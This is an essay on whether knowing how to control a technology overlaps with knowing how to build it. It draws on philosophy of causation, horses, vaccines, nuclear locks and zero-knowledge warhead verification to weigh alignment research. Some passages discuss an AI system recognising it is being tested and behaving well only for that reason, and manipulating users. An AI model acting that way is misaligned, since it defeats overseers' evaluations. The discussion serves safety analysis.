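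If Vico's principle applied to AI, the companies that make AI systems would be able to understand them. Vico could reply that these companies aren't makers in his sense, because they set up the conditions in which a network develops but don't arrange its inner elements as God arranges the elements of nature. He believed that even the makers of institutions didn't know what they were making, since legislators who passed laws because they found them useful were unknowingly carrying out the plans of divine providence. Scholars could work out afterwards what the laws had been for, but too late to help anyone steer the institutions.

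### Knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward ties knowledge to intervention. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Causation and Manipulability*, surveys theories that treat causes as means of manipulating their effects. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent the storm, so the reading is not a cause of it. Woodward defines an *intervention* as a change to one thing that can affect a second only through the first. If the second changes in response, the first is one of its causes.

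On this view, people explain an outcome by showing what it depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are constants and U stands for unknown sources of error. Suppose each extra litre of water adds 2 centimetres and each extra gram of fertiliser adds half a centimetre. A grower who gives the plant 3 more litres and 4 more grams can expect it to be 8 centimetres taller. The grower can explain the plant's height to that extent, and can control it, without knowing anything about cells or being able to make a seed.

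The equation fails if the grower applies the whole season's water on the last day, or uses a high-pressure hose that damages the plant. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, had already argued that a generalisation can explain even if it has exceptions, as long as it still holds under a relevant range of changes. Hitchcock and Woodward add that explanations are deeper when they hold under a wider range. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably still work where the equation fails.

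Their other main example is falling bodies. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall in metres to its duration in seconds: h = 4.9t². An object dropped from 4.9 metres therefore takes one second to land. On Mars it would take about 1.6 seconds, and someone who knew only Galileo's law could not predict the difference. Newton's laws take the planet's mass and radius into account, so they give the right answer for Mars even if nobody has ever dropped anything there. Control in the strict sense has to extend to such untested conditions. Knowing what a few levers do may be enough within the range people have tested, but outside that range they need a deeper understanding of the system.

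A deeper understanding of a thing doesn't always include how to build it. Newton's laws don't explain how to make a planet. A theory of plant growth would be more useful to a plant breeder, because it would involve genes and hormones, which breeders can change. So a deeper model helps builders if it identifies things they can alter. AI is more like plant breeding in this respect, because a neural network consists of numbers, and its developers can change any of them. That is a good reason to expect more overlap between knowing how to control and knowing how to build in AI than in astronomy.

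People can also extend their knowledge to more conditions without studying the internal mechanism. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing the season's total water in the equation with the amount for each week. The new equation would account for droughts and late floods, though it would still leave out physiology. They also point out that a deeper theory may be less accurate than a shallow one within the shallow one's range, since theorists often have to simplify. A grower who never does anything unusual might get better results from the equation than from the biology.

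Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, criticises this account of depth. He thinks an explanation is deep if it picks out a large range of circumstances that make no difference to the outcome. People who control a technology want to know these circumstances, whether or not knowing them makes an explanation deep. The people in charge of a bridge, for example, want to know which loads and winds will leave it standing, but a list of these, however long, would not tell them how to build a bridge.

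### The inside and the outside of an artefact

*The Sciences of the Artificial*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996), helps explain why people can know how to control a thing without knowing how to build it. Simon treats an artefact as the meeting point of an *inner environment*, its material and organisation, and an *outer environment*, the surroundings it works in. A clock's inner environment might be springs and gears, and its outer environment a mantelpiece or the cabin of a rolling ship. The clock tells the time if the two suit each other.

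Devices with very different inner environments can do the same job. A device that counts to a thousand needs at least a thousand states and a way of moving from each to the next. Simon mentions a notched wheel with a ratchet, and a row of ten electrical switches, which has 1,024 possible settings. Anyone who knows that each pulse moves the count on by one can use either device. But this is true of every such counter, so knowing it isn't enough to build one. Simon makes a similar point about the phrase "means for scratching diamonds", which describes what a design should achieve, but nobody has a design until they find a real material that is hard enough.

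People can also build a machine without being able to predict how well it will work. When engineers first designed time-sharing computers, which let many people use one machine at once, they had only fragments of theory to go on. Simon reports that most of the early designs had serious deficiencies and that most predictions of their performance were "startlingly inaccurate". Performance depended on what users asked of the machines, so engineers mainly had to build the systems and watch them in use to learn how well they worked.

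It is safest to ignore how a technology works inside when conditions are easy. People who drive over a bridge can treat it as a level surface, and they learn about the strength of its materials only if somebody overloads it. An electric motor reverses direction on command unless someone needs it to reverse faster than it can. Simon says that the inner system will "show through" under such demands. People who control a technology have to prepare for them, but the inner properties that show through are mainly those that limit performance. An inspector who sets the weight limit for a bridge has to know how strong its weakest parts are, but not how the builders got the girders across the river.

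Simon's method of predicting behaviour from outside also depends on knowing a system's aims. An economist who assumes that a company aims to maximise profit can often predict how it will change its prices in response to a sales tax, without knowing how it makes decisions. The prediction may be badly wrong if the company is trying to drive a rival out of business instead. Alignment researchers are unsure what an AI system's aims are, so they can't use them as a starting point. They would first need evidence of those aims, and Soares doubts that good behaviour alone can provide it.

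### Control without the ability to build

People have ridden horses for thousands of years, and still nobody can build one. In his manual of horsemanship, the Greek soldier Xenophon, writing in the fourth century BC, says that when a horse is frightened of an object, the rider should touch the object and lead the horse up to it gently, because hitting the horse makes it more afraid. Xenophon knew a great deal about how to change a horse's behaviour, but hardly anything about its nerves or muscles that a modern physiologist would recognise.

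In one sense people do make horses, since breeders produce them by mating a stallion with a mare. This is building by recipe, and a person can follow the recipe without being able to ride. But riding and breeding have not been entirely separate, because breeders have long favoured horses that tolerate riders and had to rely on the people who handled the animals to identify them. This selection is partly why horses are easy to control. Zebras look much like horses, but nobody has managed to domesticate them.

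Vaccination is a clearer case. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. He later exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Jenner had found a way to prevent smallpox that worked in almost everyone, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. In the late 1960s the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in which health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Eradication is more like switching something off than steering it, but doctors had used vaccination to contain outbreaks since Jenner's time.

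Smallpox was eradicated more than twenty years before 2002, when a team reported building the first working virus from chemicals, a poliovirus. Workers in the eradication campaign knew how to recognise the smallpox rash, how to keep vaccine potent in the heat and whom to vaccinate first. None of this would have helped anyone construct a smallpox virus or make it deadlier.

Jenner took his cowpox from a milkmaid who had caught it from a cow. In 2018, a Canadian laboratory reported that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail. The researchers hoped this would lead to a better vaccine, but critics objected that the same method could help someone recreate smallpox. In this case, knowing how to control a virus overlapped heavily with knowing how to make one, because the researchers were making one virus to protect against another.

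### Building without the ability to control

Simon counts corn and cattle as artefacts because people have shaped both to serve human purposes. Breeders did this for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, by repeatedly breeding from the plants or animals they liked best. They could produce fatter sheep this way, but could not say why it worked or what other traits would change.

Breeders sometimes lost control of what they had bred. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought queen bees from Africa to Brazil, hoping to breed bees that would make more honey in the tropics than European bees. Some of the colonies escaped the following year and interbred with local bees. Their descendants spread through much of the Americas and had reached Texas by 1990. They make plenty of honey in hot places, but they also defend their nests far more fiercely than European bees and have killed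 people. Brazilian beekeepers eventually learned to work with them, but by then the bees had spread far beyond Brazil.

Developers generally train a neural network by starting with random numbers inside it, measuring how far its answers are from the ones they want, and letting an algorithm adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network does the task. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 50 makes 37. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. When the team took the trained network apart, they found that it turned the two numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry, a method nobody had programmed into it. The network worked before anyone knew how, and it was tiny compared with the ones that companies sell.

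In these cases, builders succeeded without the controller's model. But Soares claims only that they could use it, and the history of breeding supports him. Once geneticists could read cattle DNA cheaply, dairy breeders began choosing bulls by their genes instead of waiting years to see how much milk a bull's daughters gave.

Breeding also shows how control research can help builders without a shared model. Someone who builds by selection needs only a way to tell better results from worse ones. If a rider reports which foals are calm, the breeder can select for calmness even if neither knows what causes it. Similarly, an AI developer could use a reliable behavioural test as a training target. What the developer gains depends on what the test measures, just as selecting for calmness produces calmer horses but not necessarily faster ones.

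### Trial and error, and systems that outthink people

Defenders of the overlap premise can reasonably point out that, in the cases of the horses and the vaccine, people learned control by repeated trial within a narrow range of conditions, and nothing they controlled could outthink them.

The trials often injured or killed people. Riders have always fallen off horses. Before Jenner, doctors protected people from smallpox by giving them a mild case of it, and roughly one or two patients in a hundred died. Society could survive these mistakes and learn from them. If the first serious failure of a powerful AI system were a catastrophe, there would be no comparable record to learn from.

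Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, caused a visible rash and changed so little that one vaccine kept working. Influenza changes enough that manufacturers revise the vaccine every year. HIV changes faster still. Scientists could produce infectious HIV from cloned DNA by the mid-1980s, but there is still no licensed vaccine against it. Doctors did learn to control the infection in patients, largely because chemists designed drugs to block enzymes the virus needs. HIV therefore counts both for and against the premise, because being able to build the virus wasn't enough to control it, but studying its inner workings did lead to control.

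The point about outthinking matters most for AI, and one of Woodward's examples helps explain it. Giving patients a drug may help them recover even if the drug does nothing, because they respond to being treated. This placebo effect means the experimenter has not made a clean intervention. A developer who tests an AI system may have the same problem. The test changes the system's task, but the system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. A horse may learn which riders it can ignore, but it doesn't behave well for years while waiting for a chance to escape.

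Doctors control for placebo effects by keeping patients from knowing who received the drug, and they don't need to understand physiology to do that. AI developers can similarly try to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. But this works only as long as the developers are better at disguising tests than the system is at detecting them. After that, they would need to tell from the system's internals whether it had classified the situation as a test.

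This reply convincingly defends the model premise, but it doesn't establish the overlap premise. It gives people a reason to look inside the machine, but what they find there may not help builders. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system is advising its users or manipulating them. They might learn in detail how the system stores information, which would probably interest builders, and still be unable to tell advice from manipulation. Or they might find an internal sign that reliably accompanies manipulation, which would be very useful for control but would not obviously make the system any better at chemistry.

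### Whether the categories are too coarse

Some critics think the question of how far capabilities and alignment overlap is badly posed. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises people for treating each as a single quantity to maximise. According to the post, saying that the two overlap a lot "buries most of the same complexity".

The post divides both capabilities and alignment into smaller categories. Some capability gains are improvements within the current paradigm, such as small adjustments to an existing architecture or to training settings. Others come from discovering a new paradigm, such as a much better architecture. Alignment is so broad that the post covers only interpretability, which itself includes several questions. Some researchers work out how much each part of a model's input contributed to its answer, while others study how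 a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. There is no reason to expect both kinds of research to help builders equally or in the same way.

The post's author guesses that most interpretability research does little to improve models within the current paradigm, because developers can try out adjustments faster than they can explain them with current tools. Tools that let developers watch a training run as it happens are an exception. The author is less sure about new paradigms, and imagines the rest of the field ignoring interpretability until one interesting result leads everyone to search it for ways to improve performance. Even then, the actual harm would depend on what these people would have discovered otherwise.

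Others accept the distinction as a rough guide for individuals choosing what to work on, but doubt that governments or institutions could rely on it. Safety researchers disagree about which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. If they had to prove in advance that a project would not advance capabilities, they might never start one.

These criticisms don't show that the overlap premise is false. Broad categories can overlap, and people can say something useful about how much. Pesticide research is a broad category too, but one can still ask how much of it would help someone make nerve gas. Some of it would, since a German chemist discovered the nerve agent tabun while looking for insecticides. The LessWrong post even says that its author agrees with the literal claim of overlap more than they did a few months earlier. But the critics do show that nobody has done the count needed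 to support the word "largely" in the premise. That would require going through alignment research finding by finding, asking what each one does for control and for building, and deciding how to weigh a minor convenience against a new architecture.

### A narrower premise

The cases support a narrower claim than the original premise. Controllers need to know about a system's inner workings when its behaviour in untried conditions depends on internal features that testing cannot reveal. What they learn also helps builders if builders can get a more powerful system by changing those features.

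This version explains why the cases differ. The smallpox campaign never had to study how the virus works internally, so it produced almost nothing that someone building a virus could use. Newton's laws give a deep understanding of how planets move, but that understanding has no use in building them, since nobody builds planets. The laboratory that assembled horsepox worked on what a builder would want to change, so its results were dangerous.

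For AI, part of the condition is nearly always met, since developers can alter any number inside their networks. Whether altering the numbers identified by control research would make a network more powerful depends on what the research finds. If researchers discovered how a network checks its own reasoning, developers could probably use that to make it reason better. But learning only how to tell when it was lying might let developers make it more honest without making it more capable.

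## Controlling nuclear weapons without revealing their design

A government may want a rival's nuclear weapons to be safe from thieves and rogue officers without wanting the rival to build better ones. Nuclear states have therefore had to decide, for each control device, whether they could share it without revealing what they knew about building weapons. If the overlap premise is right, this should be very hard. American officials did worry that one kind of lock would reveal too much about the weapon it protected. But physicists have since devised a way to check a warhead without revealing anything about its design to the inspector.

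### A lock that might reveal the weapon

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless somebody enters the right code. Most PALs disable themselves after a certain number of wrong attempts. A PAL determines who can use a weapon and does not make the explosion larger, so designing one seems to require knowing how to control a weapon but not how to build one.

Some American officials doubted that the United States could share its nuclear weapon controls without revealing the weapons' design. Sanger and Broad (2007) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that the Bush administration debated giving permissive action links (PALs) to Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable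 in the world to terrorists. Other officials feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Clinton administration had decided against sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s. Its experts thought the technology might improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked.

A PAL can reveal something about a weapon because designers build it into the weapon to make it hard to bypass. A padlock on a storage crate would reveal nothing about the bomb inside, but a thief could cut it off. According to Sanger and Broad, some of the delicate details concern how designers integrate the PAL. An engineer who learned why it was placed where it was might also learn something about the parts around it. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which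 Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive information about weapons.

Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that sharing with Pakistan would be illegal. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other states "in any way" to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty counts only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and Pakistan's first tests were in 1998. A legal analysis concluded that helping Pakistan's weapons programme, even with purely protective equipment, would violate both international and American law.

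This makes the refusal weaker evidence of overlap, since lawyers might have blocked even a lock that revealed nothing. The Chinese case is better evidence, because China counts as a nuclear-weapon state and the objections that Sanger and Broad report were about what the technology would reveal. But these were officials' fears, and other experts disagreed. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wanted to share PALs with any country that had nuclear weapons, because he thought preventing unauthorised use mattered most.

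A lock might also help a weapons programme without adding to its knowledge, because a government that trusts its locks can keep more of its weapons ready for use. Nielsen has a similar worry about alignment, which he thinks speeds up AI companies by making their products acceptable.

Instead of PALs, the United States gave Pakistan almost $100 million worth of other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, fences, surveillance systems and training. None of this required either country to discuss how a warhead works, because a fence protects a warhead in the same way whatever its design. But a fence doesn't stop an officer who is already inside it. The Americans also had trouble finding out whether Pakistan was using the equipment, because Pakistan did not want to reveal where its weapons were or how much bomb fuel it was producing. A former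 official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

Pakistan might have turned down PALs anyway. Pakistanis suspected American technology in their warheads could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. Many in the military also believed the aid programme's real purpose was to learn how to find and disable the arsenal. To rule out a hidden switch, Pakistani engineers would have had to take the lock apart and understand it thoroughly, which some American officials wanted to prevent.

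The United States has passed on nuclear knowledge while disclosing very little. From the early 1970s, French scientists described their approaches to warhead design and American scientists indicated whether these were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance", or sometimes "20 questions". Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility among about a million, so limiting an expert to "yes" and "no" doesn't keep a design secret if the other side can choose the questions.

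### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Arms inspectors need a yes-or-no answer about whether a warhead is real, without any information about its design. Past agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, so inspectors could count missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container on its way to dismantlement held a real warhead and not a dummy. Physicists call the country that owns the warhead the *host*, and it cannot let inspectors look inside. Such inspections are only one part of controlling a whole arsenal.

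*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes two older methods of verifying warheads. Inspectors can test for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the host knows exactly which fakes would pass. Or they can compare each item with a *template*, a reference warhead they already accept as genuine. With either method, an instrument usually measures something secret, and an *information barrier* analyses the result electronically and displays only a green or a red light. The risk is that the host has tampered with the electronics, or that the inspectors can extract more from them than the colour of the light.

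Glaser and colleagues propose a *zero-knowledge proof*, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If Bob counts equal numbers in these two buckets, he can be fairly confident that the bags held equal numbers too. But he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets, so he can't work out how many the bags held.

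Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested it on real objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). In their version, a beam of neutrons passes through the item to a row of detectors. Some parts of the item stop more neutrons than others, so the detector counts form a kind of shadow picture of the inside. To keep this picture secret, the host exposes each detector to neutrons before the inspection, giving it more where the picture will be dark and less where it will be bright. This earlier exposure is called the *preload*.

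Suppose there are three detectors and a genuine warhead would produce counts of 300, 700 and 500. The host preloads them with 700, 300 and 500:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Added by a genuine item | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Total for the genuine item | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a false item | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Total for the false item | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

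If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with the count it would have reached had it started empty with nothing in the beam. The inspector knew that number in advance, and so learns nothing about the warhead from seeing it three times.

Counts vary at random. When the expected count is 1,000, the standard deviation is its square root, about 32, so 1,100 is about three standard deviations too high. A genuine item would produce a deviation that large in at least one of the three detectors in roughly one inspection out of 200. If both sides wanted more certainty, they could run the beam for longer. With four times as many neutrons, the standard deviation would be about 63, and the false item would exceed the expected count by 400, or more than six standard deviations.

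The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the preloads were exact numbers, only the neutrons that passed through the item would vary. The first count would then have a standard deviation of about 17 and the second about 26, and an inspector who saw many results could infer the 300 and the 700. Preloading with neutrons solves this because the preload also varies at random, making the total variation the same in every detector. But the host plans the preloads from its own measurements of a warhead, and any error in those measurements would reappear in every inspection. Philippe and colleagues point out that the host can make this error as small as it likes by taking more measurements.

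### Why the host cannot cheat with a false preload

The host has to prepare the preloads in private, so it could cheat. In the example, preloads of 600, 300 and 500 would make every detector read 1,000 for the false item.

To prevent this, the host must bring two sets of preloaded detectors, which it claims are identical. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use for the reference warhead and which for the item under inspection. Suppose the host brings one correct set and one false set. If the false set goes behind the false item, every total is 1,000 and the cheating goes undetected. If the inspector assigns them the other way round, the first detector reads 900 for the reference warhead and 1,100 for the false item. Two false sets would be worse for the host, because the reference warhead would then read 900 under either assignment.

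A cheating host therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds with fresh preloads each round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

Philippe and colleagues work out the odds for larger inspections. Let n be the number of objects, including the reference, and let β be the greatest chance that the measurement misses a mismatch between an object and its preload. A cheating host does best by faking either one item or all of them except the reference. Its chance of escape is then at most

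1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, this comes to 0.19. The first term is the chance that the inspector matches every preload with the object the host intended, and the second is the chance that the inspector doesn't but the measurement misses the mismatch. Faking half of the items would be much riskier for the host. With five fakes among ten objects, there are 252 ways to distribute the false preloads, and only one matches them all to the fakes.

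The protocol protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest. A host that cheats risks revealing some of them. In the example, the inspector learns from the 1,100 that the fake lets through more neutrons than the real warhead at that point.

Philippe and colleagues demonstrated their method on cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood instead of a warhead. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Since the detectors contain no electronics, the host can't reprogram them and the inspector can't bug them. The team preloaded seven detectors and repeated each measurement ten times, which gave an expected total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. For a genuine arrangement of cubes, the counts differed from this total by amounts consistent with chance. In three false arrangements, the team swapped the pattern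 from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. Chance would produce discrepancies as large as those that resulted less than once in a thousand trillion trials. In a fourth, they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, which caused a smaller discrepancy that chance would produce about once in 77 trials. They suggest a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small. They measured the cubes from only one angle and at one neutron energy, and have yet to show that the method works with nuclear material.

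### The trusted reference

The inspector in this protocol doesn't need to know how to build a warhead and doesn't learn how. But the protocol establishes only that the items match the reference. If the reference were a dummy, identical dummies would pass.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose a reference from the warheads on active missiles or other delivery systems. A host could defeat this only by putting dummies on weapons it relies on for its defence. The inspectors' confidence in the reference comes from where they found it, so they need not understand how it works. But someone who knew the design must have made it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes a zero-knowledge method that uses neutrons of a different energy and also compares each object with a "previously authenticated template".

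The calculation of the host's chances assumes that any significantly different object gives a different reading from at least one angle at some neutron energy, and somebody also has to show that this is true of fakes. Glaser and colleagues expect both countries to search extensively for ways to fool the system. People who know how warheads work would be best at finding them, but each country could use its own experts without telling the other what they knew.

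So controllers can use a method like this without the builders' knowledge, provided that somebody with that knowledge has already made the reference item. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that the reference and the inspected items share. An AI regulator could use comparison to check that a company was running the same model safety testers had examined. But if nobody knows whether the tested model would behave well in untried conditions, confirming that the company's model is identical won't settle the question.

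### What rivals could share about AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues consider which kinds of AI safety research countries such as the United States and China could work on together. They judge each area by four risks: that the work could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, help a rival's AI more than one's own, expose sensitive information about other technologies, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage or other harm. They conclude that cooperation would be easier on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the last two.

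*Verification* here means confirming claims about AI systems or the hardware they run on, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Like the warhead protocol, it can often be limited to claims that one side has already made. Bucknall and colleagues think this kind of work is unlikely to make AI more capable, though mathematical methods for proving how a system behaves might reveal properties its developers didn't know about. Inspectors at a data centre might also learn about its security, and a country that helped design a verification system could hide a back door in it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. Pakistan could hardly have asked for that with a PAL, because the Americans wanted to keep its design secret.

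*Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents or for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly codify what both sides already know, so neither learns much about building the technology. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. People can run safety experiments on a jointly owned computing cluster, but they can also use it to train stronger models. Software for safety research might also speed up other research, though perhaps not by much, since so many tools already exist.

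*Evaluations* test what a model can do or how safe it is. The knowledge needed to test a model well may help developers improve it, even though running the test doesn't. For example, testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in joint tests for false or biased answers. They also think rivals could more safely cooperate on evaluating the monitoring systems that surround a model than on evaluating the model itself.

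These are expert judgements about where knowledge might leak, and nobody has measured how much would leak. The four areas don't include interpretability, where Soares expects findings to be most useful to builders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also cites PALs as a precedent but is more cautious. It suggests the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation altogether and instead discussing topics such as risk management protocols and incident reporting with China.

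## Whether control can be worked out before the machine exists

The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, more than fifteen years after it exploded the first one, so the engineers who designed the locks had real weapons to work with. Some people think control always has to come after building, because nobody can know how to control a machine that doesn't exist yet. If they are right, control research lags behind building whether or not the overlap premise holds.

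### Predicting an invention

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how knowledge will grow. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. He was attacking *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out what will happen to their society, as Marxists did when they expected capitalism to collapse. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), sets out his argument.

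Popper thought the claim about knowledge was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In the blog post's example, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also claimed to have a logical proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He concluded that no society can predict its own future science.

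Alasdair MacIntyre tells a story to the same effect in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that the prediction is already out of date, because describing a wheel that fully amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre applies this only to inventions that depend on a radically new concept, so a slightly faster cart would not count.

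Alasdair MacIntyre also argues that people can sometimes explain an innovation afterwards even though they could not have predicted it, according to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's student outline of his book. This is a reason for caution with historical cases, because the way to control an old technology may look obvious now even if nobody could have worked it out in advance.

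Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. He counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet, so it follows that nobody has it now, but not that there is any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor would be right to tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but the exam might contain no such questions. The article considers it a good bet that people will make discoveries nobody now expects, but bases this on past experience, not logic.

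I think no proof about knowledge in general can settle how much people still have to learn before they can control a particular machine.

### How much a controller has to know in advance

Even if Popper and MacIntyre are right, people may know enough about an invention to control it without being able to predict it in full. A Stone Age family that had dragged heavy loads over logs could have known that anything that rolls easily will run away down a slope, and that a stone wedged in front will hold it. Both facts apply to any wheel, so the family could have known how to hold one on a slope without ever thinking of a hub. But they could hardly have known that an ungreased wooden axle can get hot enough to smoke, because that depends on how the wheel is attached.

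Mises Wire mentions a similar case, though its writer prefers the argument from definition. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They could have asked who should decide what to broadcast, but not how to protect repairmen from the high voltage inside the set.

Popper accepted that people can make conditional predictions, which state what will happen if something else does, and distinguished them from prophecies, which state that something will happen. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he contrasts the advice that a shelter must have certain supports to survive a typhoon with a forecast that a typhoon is coming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought long-term prophecies were possible only for isolated, stable and repetitive systems such as the solar system, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses.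 People who want to control a machine can often manage with conditional predictions. They need to know what a reactor would do if its reaction sped up, but they don't need to know when somebody will build one.

Popper's argument is also about what nobody knows yet, and builders often understand the principle of a machine years before they get one to work. Controllers can use the same principle in the meantime. This interval may disappear when people build by recipe. If developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, control researchers have little to work from beforehand. The argument from time is therefore stronger for present-day AI than for machines that engineers design from theory.

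*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* considers a more extreme case, the *Singularity*, a hypothetical time when machines become so much more intelligent than people that people can no longer follow what happens. The paper places speculation about the Singularity on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy, because people regard the Singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. Engineers can make conditional predictions about such machines to the extent that they design them, as they can about a typhoon shelter, but those predictions would be worth little to the extent that the machines are beyond human understanding.

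### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. Decades later, planners could see that whole suburbs depended on cars, but people were already living in those suburbs.

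Collingridge was writing about control by society, which includes deciding whether to have a technology at all. Engineers face the same dilemma when they try to make a machine safe. For example, they might discover half of a new vehicle's undiscovered faults every five years, while the share of faults they can still fix cheaply also halves every five years. If they can make only one round of changes, they do best to make it after five years, when they know about half the faults and can fix half of those cheaply, or a quarter of the total. If theory had revealed half the faults before they built the first vehicle, they could have fixed all of those cheaply, which is twice as many.

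Collingridge recommended technologies whose faults people can detect quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. In social policy, Popper similarly favoured pursuing one specific goal at a time, so that people could notice unintended effects and adjust. Both approaches require the first mistakes to be small enough for people to survive them.

### The neutrons that arrive late

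The first nuclear reactor is the best counterexample to the claim that a machine must exist before anyone can work out how to control it. In late 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Each split, or *fission*, releases two or three neutrons, which can split more atoms. A reactor is an arrangement of uranium and other materials in which this chain reaction sustains itself.

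Its behaviour depends mainly on the *multiplication factor* k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Operators can lower k by pushing in rods of a material that absorbs neutrons, such as cadmium. If a generation lasts l seconds and k is close to 1, the power P after t seconds is

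P(t) = P(0) e^((k−1)t/l)

In many reactors, neutrons released at the moment of fission last about 0.0001 seconds. If these were the only neutrons and k were 1.001, the power would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.1 seconds, or about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for anyone to stop by moving a rod by hand. Neutrons last roughly ten times longer in a reactor made of graphite and natural uranium, like the first one, but the power would still grow by a factor of e every second, which is alarming.

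Early in 1939, Richard Roberts and colleagues at the Carnegie Institution in Washington discovered that some neutrons come out late. They come from fragments of the split atoms, which can take seconds or even a minute to release them. In uranium-235, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are late, with an average delay of about 13 seconds. The average length of a generation is then

0.0001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

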